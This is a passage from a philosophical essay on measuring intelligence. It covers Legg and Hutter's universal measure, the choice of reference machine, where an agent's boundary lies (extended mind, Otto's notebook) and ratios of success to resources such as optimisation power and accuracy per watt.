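The AI researcher Pei Wang, whose own definition falls on the "wrong" side of their division, replied in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that limited resources are a defining feature of intelligence. In his view, a system with enough knowledge and resources for a task only has to compute, so the task requires no intelligence. He adds that systems with limited resources differ fundamentally from those with unlimited resources, and don't necessarily become more like them when given more. This is a good reason not to use AIXI as a model for real agents, but a weaker objection to the score itself, which applies to limited agents too.

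### The directory searchers

Agent A searches the directory by repeatedly halving it, while agent B reads from the top at 100,000 times A's speed. How they compare on this measure depends on what happens in a round. If the agent receives a name and has to return the entry, the environment waits while it searches, so A and B both answer correctly in one round and tie.

If each look at the directory is an action, and finding the name on the nth look earns 1/n, A averages about 0.053 and B about 0.000014. B's speed is useless here because the reward depends only on the number of looks. An environment can also keep running while the agent searches, if each round lasts one unit of time and the agent can reply that it is still searching. If finding the name in the nth unit earns 1/n, A still averages 0.053 but B averages 0.29. Agent C, which reads from a tape, averages 0.052, nearly as much as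 A.

All these environments are computable, so the full sum includes them. Even the highest-scoring searcher would have a tiny total, because all three can only search.

### A better mind or a bigger one

The best reason to accept the measure is that other people care about what an agent can do. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and a chess player has to answer an opponent's moves however the opponent found them. We can also judge results without examining an agent's internal workings, so the same standard can apply to agents that work in completely different ways.

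The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems intelligent in conversation but only looks up its answers in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care whether an agent is clever or absurdly inefficient, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a table can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. It has to list what AIXI would do in enough of the opening rounds that the later ones hardly affect the score. With ten possible perceptions per round, a table covering twenty rounds would need more than 10^20 entries.

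The most serious objection is that the score cannot distinguish a better program from greater resources. If the generalist in the toy case improves from 0.6 to 0.8 at alternation, its score rises by 0.025, whether someone rewrote its program or gave it more memory. Giving an agent a billion dollars would probably raise its score as well. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) treats an agent as an algorithm together with the hardware that runs it, so measured intelligence explicitly depends on both.

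A defender could reply that we can run two algorithms on the same computer and compare their scores. This works for programs but not for a person and a crow, and it relies on a rule about equal equipment that the definition does not contain. The measure still works as an account of achieving more, but the objection succeeds if "more intelligent" means achieving more with the same resources, or making better use of whatever resources one has.

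### The choice of reference machine

The ranking has another weakness, unrelated to the agents' resources. K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing machines alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for long programs, but the formula gives short programs most of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on performance in the others.

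Suppose the toy case used a machine with chess built in, so that chess took 1 bit, the levers 3 and alternation 4. No program's length would change by more than 5 bits, but the specialist would now win 0.55 to 0.19.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports the more troubling result that, for any environment, some reference machine makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in that environment.

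Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is also vulnerable to the choice of machine. They take an arbitrary policy and construct a machine that gives great weight to an environment in which any departure from the policy means zero reward forever. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small reward, so it never learns that the punishment isn't real. It may then score close to the minimum when an ordinary machine is used for scoring. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine, so Hutter's own measure is subjective.

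Prediction is less vulnerable, because a predictor sees what happens next whatever it guessed, while an agent may never see the results of actions it avoids. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in their preferred languages and translate them for that machine. But the proposal concerns prediction, and agreeing on a machine would not by itself stop an agent from avoiding actions it wrongly expects to be disastrous.

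Attempts to find a natural machine have not succeeded. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the distribution it needed does not exist. Requiring a short translation program does not help either, because one must first choose the machine to translate to. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over all universal machines, but this still requires choosing how much weight to give each machine, and the paper proves that it yields the same class of weightings as choosing a single machine.

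The problem may be milder in practice. Legg and Hutter report that the order of simple agents, such as those on their ladder, did not depend much on which natural machine was chosen. Genewein and colleagues think the choice may have practical effects, and suggest training AI systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. They also mention restricting the measure to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future. This could rule out the strangest environments, but the people who chose the tasks would then influence the ranking, as the designers of IQ tests do.

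## Where an agent ends and its resources begin

A blog post, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, objects to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence because a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in many environments without making them any more intelligent. The money would help even someone who spent none of it on courses or free time to study. To exclude it from a measure of intelligence, we need an agent boundary, a line between the agent and its surroundings. Separating skill from resources always depends on such a line, because we cannot give two agents equal surroundings until we know what counts as surroundings.

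### Money, charm and muscle

A reader of the post replied that wealth is a fact about the state of the world, not about the agent. In the universal intelligence formula, the starting bank balance is part of each environment, and the agent brings only its way of reasoning.

Suppose an agent starts poor in one environment, which has a weight of 1/8, and rich in another, which has a weight of 1/16. If it would earn 0.2 in the first and 0.7 in the second, its weighted total from the two is about 0.069, however much money it has today. If the money were part of the agent and went with it into every environment, the agent would earn 0.7 in both, and the total would be about 0.131. So an agent's current wealth raises its score only if we count that wealth as part of the agent.

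The blogger answered that other advantages are harder to assign to the environment, since charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the person and help in many environments. The reader replied that an algorithm could be charismatic, if it had social skills or learned them easily, but it could not be physically strong, so strength must be a feature of the environment. That is true of Legg and Hutter's agents, which are functions that turn a history into an action. It is less convincing for people because, as the blogger pointed out, a person's intelligence depends on their body as much as their strength does, so assigning muscles to the environment because they are physical would mean assigning brains to it too.

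The reader conceded that the boundary is less clear for an embedded agent, one that is physically part of the world it acts in. Such an agent could spend its billion dollars on extra memory, which would change how it turns histories into actions.

We also can't exclude wealth on the ground that it is less widely useful than intelligence. The blogger estimates that a billion US dollars would have helped anyone in any country between 1900 and 2020 achieve most of their goals. Knowing when each US president was born and died helps with far fewer goals, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence.

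### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

The blogger suggests a different test, which is whether a trait helps an agent choose plans that suit its values. Intelligence does this as well as helping the agent carry out its plans, whereas wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. Someone with good intentions but a harmful plan may change the plan after becoming more intelligent, but may only do the harm faster after becoming richer.

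This explains why a billion dollars seems different from a better education. It also matches the process-based verdict on the directory searchers, since A has the better plan and B's speed only helps it carry out a worse one. But speed can also help an agent choose. A chess program that runs ten times as fast can examine more lines of play before it moves, so it will usually choose better moves by the same method. Memory can improve choices too, and so can money if its owner hires good advisers. The test therefore separates what helps an agent choose a plan from what only helps carry it out, but it doesn't separate skill from cognitive resources.

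The test also offers little guidance on skill in carrying out a plan. Pavese thinks a carpenter's work at the bench is itself intelligent. The blogger accepts that intelligence helps with execution, but the test gives no reason to count the carpenter's manual skill and not a weightlifter's strength.

### Seat, shape and situation

The philosopher Ernest Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries, and divides a complete competence into three parts. The first, which he calls the seat, is the lasting ability in the brain, nervous system and body, which a good driver keeps even when asleep or drunk. The second is shape, the driver's present condition, such as being awake and sober. The third is situation, which covers surroundings such as the road surface and the light. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), he points out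 that archers in a competition have little control over any of the three. They must shoot when their turn comes, even if they are tired or the light is poor, and can't put it off to practise.

We can sort cognitive resources in the same way:

| Resource | Usual place | When it might belong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Seat | Shape, if drink leaves less of it usable |
| Speed of thought | Seat | Shape, if tiredness reduces it |
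| Sleep | Shape | Seat, if years without enough of it do lasting damage |
| Notebook | Situation | Seat, if its owner relies on it as others rely on memory |
| Helpers | Situation | Seat, if the agent depends on them just as constantly |

Sosa's division helps us interpret a single performance. A chess player who loses after a sleepless night may still have the better seat. But the seat contains both skill and capacity. For SF, the student who learned to recall 79 digits, it contained both his method of coding digits as running times and his ordinary short-term memory, so we cannot use the division to determine which of them produced his score.

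The division between an agent and its resources also depends on people's interests. Sosa says that a disposition counts as a competence only relative to the shapes and situations that a community cares about. People don't judge drivers by how they would drive underwater or drunk, for example. He also denies that the cyclist Lance Armstrong's drug-aided disposition to succeed was a competence, although the drugs made success more likely. Most people would probably be more lenient about coffee before an exam, although it also changes a person's shape.

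*Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* argues that competences are intrinsic to the agent, even though they are sensitive to context. It rejects the view that a complete competence belongs partly to the surroundings if it needs the right situation. Others instead extend the agent's boundary to include some of its surroundings.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

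Clark and Chalmers rely on the principle that if we would count a process as thinking had it happened in the head, we should count it as thinking wherever it happens. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so they are using the screen to think. If a brain implant turned shapes as fast as the button does, we would regard it as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the two.

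For Clark and Chalmers, whether a resource counts as part of an agent's mind depends on whether it is generally there when the agent needs it. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, has easy access to it and automatically trusts what it contains. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. Another person could qualify too, and they cite the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife remembered people's names for him. One objection is that real mental resources are portable, since Inga has her memory wherever she goes but anyone could take Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers agree that the set of abilities a person always carries is interesting in its own right, but they reply that people could always carry a calculator too, and that brains also lose abilities for a while during sleep or drunkenness.

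These conditions are a usable test of whether a resource is part of someone's mind, but they do not settle where to draw the line for intelligence. Clark and Chalmers are arguing about beliefs, and knowing a museum's address does not make Otto or Inga intelligent. Treating inner and outer resources alike could also move the boundary inwards. Clark and Chalmers note that Simon once suggested treating memory in the head as an external resource, which the real thinking processes search much as they search the environment. They suspect that this would make the mind too small for most people. But this narrower boundary suits a comparison of skill alone, because it leaves little inside except the agent's methods.

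### Agents in contexts

In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), Barack, a philosopher and neuroscientist, and Jaegle, an AI researcher, apply a similar idea to intelligence. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to agents in contexts, not to agents alone.

Their argument starts with a way of finding out what has a disposition. A battery, a wire and a socket, properly connected, will light any bulb that someone screws in. All three are needed, so the disposition belongs to them together. In philosophy, a "fink" is something that stops a disposition from showing itself. Barack and Jaegle add the "autofink", a system that would have to be its own fink. If the battery alone were disposed to light bulbs, its lack of a wire and socket would always prevent it from doing so, making it an autofink. Autofinks are impossible, so either the battery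 lacks the disposition or we have picked out the wrong system.

Barack and Jaegle then describe three people with Alzheimer's disease. Otto, now without a notebook, is looking for the Metropolitan Museum in Manhattan. He turns at random, but the street grid limits where he can go and he eventually arrives. Notto has a notebook and arrives more reliably. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can find nothing to guide him back to his car. Otto and Wotto differ mainly in their surroundings, so they conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan. They argue that every agent needs a suitable context to perform its tasks, so every agent considered alone would be an autofink.

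Barack and Jaegle discuss an objection they call profound. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. Otto may need the street grid in the same way. They admit that the autofink test cannot distinguish what a system needs from what it contains, so they add a second condition, which excludes anything present across types of task. Otto needs oxygen for tennis and mathematics as well as for navigation, so oxygen is not part of the intelligent system.

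This condition also seems to exclude a notebook that its owner used for everything. For Clark and Chalmers, constant use helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind, so the two accounts treat constant use in opposite ways in their shared example. The objection about the plant is stronger than the reply. A match is flammable even though it will not burn without air, and we can compare two matches by striking both in the same air. Intelligence could likewise belong to the agent even if the agent can show it only in a suitable context.

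### Whether comparison is still possible

Barack and Jaegle accept that their view limits comparison. They imagine Fred, a Stone Age craftsman who makes the best axes of his time, and George, who lives in the year 3000 and makes far better tools by pushing buttons. Fred would do badly on a modern aptitude test, while George would lack the skills needed in Fred's world. Raising both from infancy in George's world would not settle which is more intelligent, because Fred succeeded partly through his willingness to obey a master for years, and that trait might not help him there. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the intelligence of agents in different contexts has no common measure.

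This might make all comparisons impossible. Otto with his notebook in the morning is in a slightly different context from Otto with his notebook in the evening, so we could not compare even these two. Barack and Jaegle answer with an analogy to the equation of a straight line, y = mx + b. The slope m and the intercept b are parameters, which stay fixed for any one line, while x and y are variables, which change along it. Similarly, changing a parameter of a context creates a new agent-in-context, but changing a variable does not. If the time of day is a variable and the notebook is a parameter, we can compare Otto with the notebook to Otto without it by counting how often each arrives over many mornings and evenings.

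They decline to say which features belong in which group, so their answer shows only that agents can be compared once someone has assigned the features. That choice can determine the result. For example, A's advantage over B at equal speed almost disappears if the order of the directory counts as a variable.

We could also compare agents from different contexts by testing both agents in each context. If Fred did better in his own world and George did better in his, we would learn something about both of them, but we would not have a single ranking.

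### Surroundings that serve as memory

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how an environment can serve as an agent's memory. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made another particular observation earlier. For example, a reader folds the corner of a page when she stops. When she sees the fold again, she can infer that she previously saw the page unfolded.

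They prove that if a history of two or more observations contains an artifact, at least one observation can be left out without losing information about the next observation. In symbols, I(O; H) = I(O; H′), where O is the next observation, H is the full history, H′ is the shortened history, and I is the amount of information one thing carries about another. The agent does not need to store the earlier observation, because the artifact implies it.

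Martin and colleagues also trained simulated agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, rewarding them only for reaching it. They measured an agent's capacity by its number of adjustable weights. In the simpler of their two designs, an agent that had 16 weights per action and could see the shortest path marked on the grid did better than one that had 64 weights per action and no path. They conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights. It probably replaced more, because agents of this design needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal without a path.

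It is less clear that the path replaced memory. In this design, agents with fewer weights also saw a smaller image, so the number of weights measured eyesight as well as memory. The second design, a neural network that always saw the full image, showed the effect only at some sizes. The researchers also drew the path themselves, so it recorded their knowledge of the route, not anything the agent had done. Even geometric landmarks let some agents match larger ones, perhaps because the landmarks made places easier to tell apart.

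Another experiment is closer to the case of Otto's notebook. The agent left a trail that gradually faded, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. An agent with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one. The evidence was weaker for agents with 400 weights.

In a talk with the same title, Martin (2026) explains the reasoning behind the experiments. Achieving a goal requires a fixed amount of capacity, and that capacity can come only from the agent or the environment. If an agent achieves the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest. The first premise is doubtful because the memory a task needs depends on the method, as Williams showed by proving that computers can trade time for memory. An agent can simply follow a marked path, for example, so the path may reduce what the agent needs to remember without storing anything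 for it. Still, the experiments suggest a practical way to measure outside help, which is to find how much larger an agent of the same design must be to do as well without it.

### Thinking and expressing thought

The boundary can also run through an agent's body. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, the computer scientists Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) discuss the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost the ability to speak and communicated through speech-generating equipment and assistants who followed his facial cues. His slow output would have severely hindered him on ordinary intelligence tests, but a low score would not have shown that he lacked intelligence. They also describe Kate Allatt, whom others believed to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. When she began to communicate, she gained a way to express her thinking,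 which had not itself improved.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose giving every subject the same task through an interface adapted to that subject. The interface must not reveal part of the solution or hide any of the problem. The examiner would try different time limits and different levels of detail in the signals, then use the settings at which the subject scored best.

Allowing unlimited time removes the penalty for slow speech, but it can also remove the penalty for slow thought. Suppose two people each take ten minutes to answer a question, but one thinks for nine minutes and speaks for one, while the other thinks for one and speaks for nine. With unlimited time they tie. An examiner could separate them by asking equally hard yes-or-no questions, which the first person would answer in about nine minutes and the second in about one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that time should count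 when speed is part of the ability being tested, but someone still has to decide whether it is.

Resources for expressing thought can also be resources for thinking. Clark and Chalmers mention long multiplication on paper and a philosopher who develops her ideas as she writes. Someone who cannot hold a pen may therefore lose a way of working things out, and an interface that only records answers would not restore it.

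### Stating the boundary

These cases support the rule that any comparison of intelligence must state what counts as part of each agent, which surroundings the agents share and which may differ. Notto navigates better than Otto if the notebook counts as part of Notto, but the difference may disappear if we treat the notebook as part of the surroundings and lend Otto a copy. IQ tests exclude most aids. One could also test a person together with pen and paper, a combination Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call a hybrid, but the score would then describe the hybrid rather than the person alone.

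The rule doesn't determine where the boundary should go. An employer whose staff will always have computers has good reason to test applicants with them. A teacher may have good reason to take the computer away, if she wants to know what a pupil can do unaided. The employer and the teacher may rank the same two people in opposite orders without either making a mistake. The rule also doesn't separate skill from resources inside the boundary. Even if Otto's notebook is part of Otto, his success depends on how many pages it has and how well he has organised them.

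## Dividing success by the resources spent

The simplest way to compare unequal agents is to divide what each achieves by the resources it uses, once we have decided what belongs to each agent and which resources to count. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2008, when he defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. He wanted to avoid ranking natural selection alongside human engineers merely because its products are impressive. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) says that natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments, and argues that human engineers with the same resources would far surpass biology.

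### Optimisation power

The proposal needs a measure of success that works for agents with different goals. Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with numbers called utilities, but these have no natural scale. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its choices unchanged. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts, therefore counts outcomes instead. We list everything that could have happened, rank the list by the agent's preferences, and find what share of it is at least as good as the actual result. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is

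OP = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of possible outcomes)

A result in the best half of the outcomes scores 1 bit, a result in the best quarter scores 2, and each further bit halves the share again. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because good results can be very rare. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

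In the directory search, one entry in 1,000,000 is correct, so finding it is worth 19.9 bits. All three searchers find it and earn the same 19.9 bits. Dividing by what each spends on its longest search separates them:

| Agent | Bits per look | Bits per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| A (halves the list) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B (reads everything, fast) | 0.00002 | 2.0 |
| C (reads a tape) | 0.00002 | 0.2 |

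A is 50,000 times as efficient as B per look, but only half as efficient per unit of time. The proposal includes no rule for choosing which column to use.

We also have to average over many attempts. Someone who opens the directory at random, looks once and gives up can score 19.9 bits for a single look. But this happens once in a million tries, so the guesser averages 0.00002 bits per look, the same as B on its longest search.

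The figure of 19.9 bits depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are "found" and "not found", success is worth 1 bit. Counting this way would lower A's and B's scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged, but it could reverse a comparison between a searcher and a chess player. One reader asked Yudkowsky how to choose a way of counting, given that real outcomes don't come in separate units.

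The figure also depends on what the agent wants. After any 30 coin tosses, we could imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to something only if doing so shortens our description of what it does. Describing a mind that wanted those 30 results takes at least as long as listing the results.

### Hanson's objection

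The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how much a firm produces from each combination of inputs, such as workers and machines. One can then study its slopes, which measure how much output rises when one input increases and the others stay the same.

The searchers show why slopes matter as well as averages. In 10 units of time, A can be sure of finding a name in a directory of up to 1,023 entries, worth 10 bits, while B can handle 1,000,000 entries, worth 20 bits. B therefore averages 2 bits per unit of time and A averages 1. But A has the higher slope, because an eleventh unit lets it handle 2,047 entries, a gain of 1 bit, while B can then handle 1,100,000, a gain of only 0.14 bits.

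An agent's ratio can also change with the size of the task, even if the agent stays the same. On a directory of 1,000 entries, B gains 0.01 bits per look, 500 times its score on the full directory, although its method and speed are the same. A gains about 1 bit per look on both directories. A single ratio describes an agent well only if the agent's success grows in proportion to the resources it uses, as A's does when we measure success in bits.

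In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both minds have the same ratio of bits to calculations, but he thought the second was probably better designed. An 80-bit result is about a trillion times as rare as a 40-bit one, and the second mind needed only twice the computation to reach it. He said he had meant the division mainly to say "pay attention to resources used".

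He also asked whether Hanson's slopes were much better, since a slope divides extra output by extra resources. Slopes have the same problem of choosing units, but a slope can vary with the amount of resources used, which a single ratio doesn't show. Another reader pointed out that we don't know what either of Yudkowsky's two minds would do with the other's resources. The first might gain nothing from a second trillion calculations. Testing each mind with several different amounts of resources would settle this, and the resulting performance curve would be a practical version of Hanson's function.

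Hanson admitted that his own approach was difficult because it requires grouping varied tasks and inputs into a few manageable kinds, then deciding which of a system's features count as its intelligence. For example, B's production function would show how its output depends on its speed and method, but we would still have to decide which of these counts as intelligence.

Yudkowsky suggested that we might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. For example, if we count both looks and time, A (20 looks, 20 units of time) and B (1,000,000 looks, 10 units of time) both rank above C. Neither A nor B ranks above the other, because A used fewer looks and B took less time.

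### Putting a price on unlike resources

To rank A against B, we need to set how many looks a unit of time is worth. If it is worth 100,000 looks, the two searches use almost equal resources in total. B is more efficient if a unit of time is worth more than that, and A is more efficient if it is worth less.

Economists can often take exchange rates between resources from market prices. Yudkowsky replied that this only leaves the valuation to traders, such as hedge funds, whose own judgements may be poor. We also cannot measure a whole economy's intelligence using the prices it has set, since a more capable economy might value its resources quite differently.

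We could also use the agent's own exchange rates between resources. Yudkowsky cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's principle that a well-designed agent will spread its resources so that it could not do better by moving a little from one task to another. If we knew that an agent followed this principle, we could infer from its choices what each resource was worth to it. But if an agent treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may really be twice as useful, or the agent may be bad at using its processor. We would already have to know how well the agent thinks to tell which is true.

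Some resources do not come in interchangeable units. Yudkowsky gives the example of an essay that draws on a thousand different memories. No memory could replace another, so we cannot add them up into an amount to divide by. The essay is equally hard to count as output, since a second copy adds almost nothing.

These problems affect Hanson's production function too, but less severely, because it can keep looks and time as separate inputs, whereas a single ratio has to combine them.

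### Rare results that are easy to produce

Even with one task and one resource, the numerator of the ratio can mislead. A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared the task of outputting ten million identical bits with the task of outputting ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as a music file.

Only two sequences solve the first task, all ones and all zeros, so success counts for 9,999,999 bits. Yudkowsky called this the "alternating-bits problem" in his reply, and a strictly alternating sequence would count for the same amount. Many more files would make a pleasant song, so composing one counts for fewer bits, even though it is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

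Dividing by resources makes this worse. A program that prints ten million ones, at one step each, scores about 1 bit per step, which is as good as A's score per look. A composer's program would score fewer bits and take far more steps.

Legg, whose own measure appeared a year earlier, made the same objection in general terms. He argued that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get a huge score without being a powerful mind, because a tiny target in a vast space is sometimes trivial to hit. Another reader compared a space with one hill to a space with many. Climbing to the only peak is easier than finding the highest of many, but if the spaces are the same size, both results score the same number of bits.

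Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the pattern at once and don't notice the work their minds did. An agent that could only submit random sequences and learn whether each was right or wrong would find the first task harder than the song. He distinguished optimisation power from what impresses people. We may be impressed by the programmers who wrote Deep Blue but not by each game it wins, although the computer has to search for good moves in every game. To capture how hard a task is, he proposed also asking how easy it is to find a program that solves it.

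The reader answered that an agent restricted to right-or-wrong answers faces a different task. If the agent also learned how close each attempt was, it could change one bit at a time and keep each improvement, so the first task would again be much easier than the song. The exchange supports the objection, because the optimisation power in bits is the same whether the agent receives detailed feedback, only a yes or no, or a description of the pattern. Optimisation power measures how rare a result is under random choice, not how hard it is to achieve.

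### Small devices and large computers

A related objection is that a cheap device with one ability can have a far better ratio than a person. Suppose a person puts 1,000 numbered cards in order in half an hour. Only one of the possible orders is right, so the result is worth about 8,530 bits. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it uses about 36,000 joules in that time, and the person's ratio is about 0.24 bits per joule. If a chip could sort the same numbers with a thousandth of a joule, its ratio would be about 8.5 million bits per joule.

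Yudkowsky's definition is meant to exclude such devices by requiring optimisation across many domains. He contrasts humans, who can learn to build both hives and dams, with bees and beavers, which each build only one. But a narrow device can still have the higher ratio when we add more tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, the person earns 0.24 bits per joule on every one, and the chip earns nothing on the other 999. The chip's average is still about 8,500 bits per joule. Dividing total bits by total energy gives the chip an even larger lead if it spends nothing on the tasks it cannot do. To rank the person higher, we have to give breadth a separate weight, which we cannot derive from the ratio.

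Another reader objected that people ordinarily use "intelligence" to mean power, not efficiency. Suppose a supercomputer thinks as well as a third grader, and a phone with a thousandth of its resources thinks as well as a second grader. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but the phone has the higher ratio of success to resources unless third-grade thinking counts as at least 1,000 times the success of second-grade thinking.

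Yudkowsky had already reserved "optimisation power" for raw impact and "intelligence" for how well an agent uses its resources, so he could accept that the supercomputer has more power. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but not the reader's point about how people usually speak. Legg and Hutter's example of a rat that thinks as well as a human, despite having a much smaller brain, suggests that the reader is right about that.

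The phone may not even have the better program, because the ratio doesn't depend on how well that program would do on the supercomputer. If it still thought like a second-grader there, the supercomputer's own program would be better at using large resources. If it reached fifth-grade level, the phone's program would be better.

### Agents that exploit the division

An agent can also raise its ratio by trying less hard. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) wanted to turn Legg and Hutter's formula, which ignores computing time, into a practical test. To account for time, they considered either letting agents use as much as they like and adjusting their scores for the time used, or giving every agent the same limited time and scoring what it achieves.

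Schaul and colleagues call the first method "seriously flawed" because "hyperactive" agents can exploit it by acting randomly at great speed. Suppose a careful player earns 0.8 points per game and takes 10 seconds, while a random player earns 0.01 points and takes a thousandth of a second. Dividing points by time gives the careful player 0.08 per second and the random player 10. The random player's score is 125 times higher, even though it earns almost nothing in each game.

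They therefore give each agent a fixed total of time for each game. The agent may spend some of it learning, and decides when scored play begins. Its score is the average reward from the scored games it completes. They chose the average because a hyperactive agent could get a large total by playing many games poorly. With this rule, the careful player scores 0.8 and the random player 0.01.

A fixed budget still requires choosing a unit and a size. Schaul and colleagues suggest measuring time in units that don't depend on the hardware, such as the number of processor instructions. In the directory search, this would mean counting looks, and A would win with a budget of 20. If the budget were 10 units of clock time, B would win. Schaul and colleagues also suggest using a range of budgets, with half of the games at the smallest, a quarter at twice that, and so on. This favors agents that think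 well quickly over those that need a long time.

### Accuracy per watt and per joule

Engineers still have good reasons to use ratios, because electricity costs money and batteries run out. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models small enough for personal computers could take over some of the work of large models in data centres. They tested more than 20 small models on about a million questions, of which roughly half were real requests to ChatGPT and most of the rest were reasoning problems. For requests without a single right answer, another model judged whether the small model's response was at least as good as a larger model's.

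Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculated two main ratios. Accuracy per watt is the share of questions a model answers successfully divided by its average power. Accuracy per joule is the same share divided by the average energy per question, which is power multiplied by time. From 2023 to 2025, the success rate of the best small model rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, and accuracy per watt on the best available personal hardware rose by a factor of 5.3. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. Accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 18 in a 16-month comparison, with a factor of about 3 from models and 5.9 from hardware.

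The difference arises because newer hardware is faster as well as less power-hungry, and accuracy per watt doesn't account for speed. A watt measures how fast energy is used, so two equally accurate models that draw the same power get the same score, even if one answers in a second and the other takes an hour. Some of the study's results rank models differently per watt and per joule, although the study describes the rankings as the same. On one data-centre processor, a model with 32 billion adjustable weights beat a version with 8 billion per watt but lost to it per joule. The larger model answered more questions correctly but used more energy on each.

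A smaller experiment on tasks at a computer's command line shows the same reversal. The researchers ran a model called MiniMax-M2.5 on a desktop computer and on a group of eight data-centre processors, using a compressed copy on the desktop so that it would fit in memory:

| | Desktop computer | Eight data-centre processors |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Average power | 295 watts | 1,151 watts |
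| Time per task | 22.3 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00127 | 0.00035 |
| Accuracy per joule | 0.000057 | 0.000173 |

The desktop is nearly four times as good per watt, but the data-centre processors are three times as good per joule. The two machines run the same model, apart from the compression, so these differences are almost no evidence of how well the model thinks.

Accuracy per joule also depends on how many other people are using the processor. When a data-centre processor worked on 64 questions at once instead of one, accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 11 to 20. The answers were no better, but the questions shared the energy needed to run the processor.

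The study also includes a real case similar to the phone and the supercomputer. The same small model answered 38% of questions correctly on a phone that drew 9.5 watts and 44.5% on a desktop that drew 240 watts. The phone took ten times as long but still had higher accuracy per watt and per joule. It would be odd to call the phone more intelligent, since it ran the same model and answered fewer questions correctly.

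Hyperactive agents could exploit these ratios as well. One of the tests in the study offers ten answers to each question, so random guessing gets about 10% right. A guessing device that ran on a thousandth of a watt would score 100 per watt on that test, while the best small model in 2025 scored about 0.004 per watt on the full set of questions. An engineer who tried only to maximise the ratio would therefore be rewarded for building the guessing device.

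Saad-Falcon and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulation of a day of 80.2 million questions. They sent each question to a small model if that model seemed able to answer it, and to a large one otherwise. When the system choosing between the models was right 80% of the time, this used 64.3% less energy than sending every question to the large model. The questions it misdirected went to the large model, so the quality of the answers didn't fall. This approach sets a standard first and then looks for the way to meet it with the fewest resources, so an agent that uses few resources but fails the standard is ruled out.

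### Bits per joule

In a more theoretical proposal, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) suggest two ratios that use information instead of accuracy, one for learning and one for control. The first divides the information an agent has newly stored about the structure of its environment by the energy it used. The second divides the agent's control, in bits, by its expected energy use in joules. Control depends on how many different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about, so an agent that can choose among eight equally distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits.

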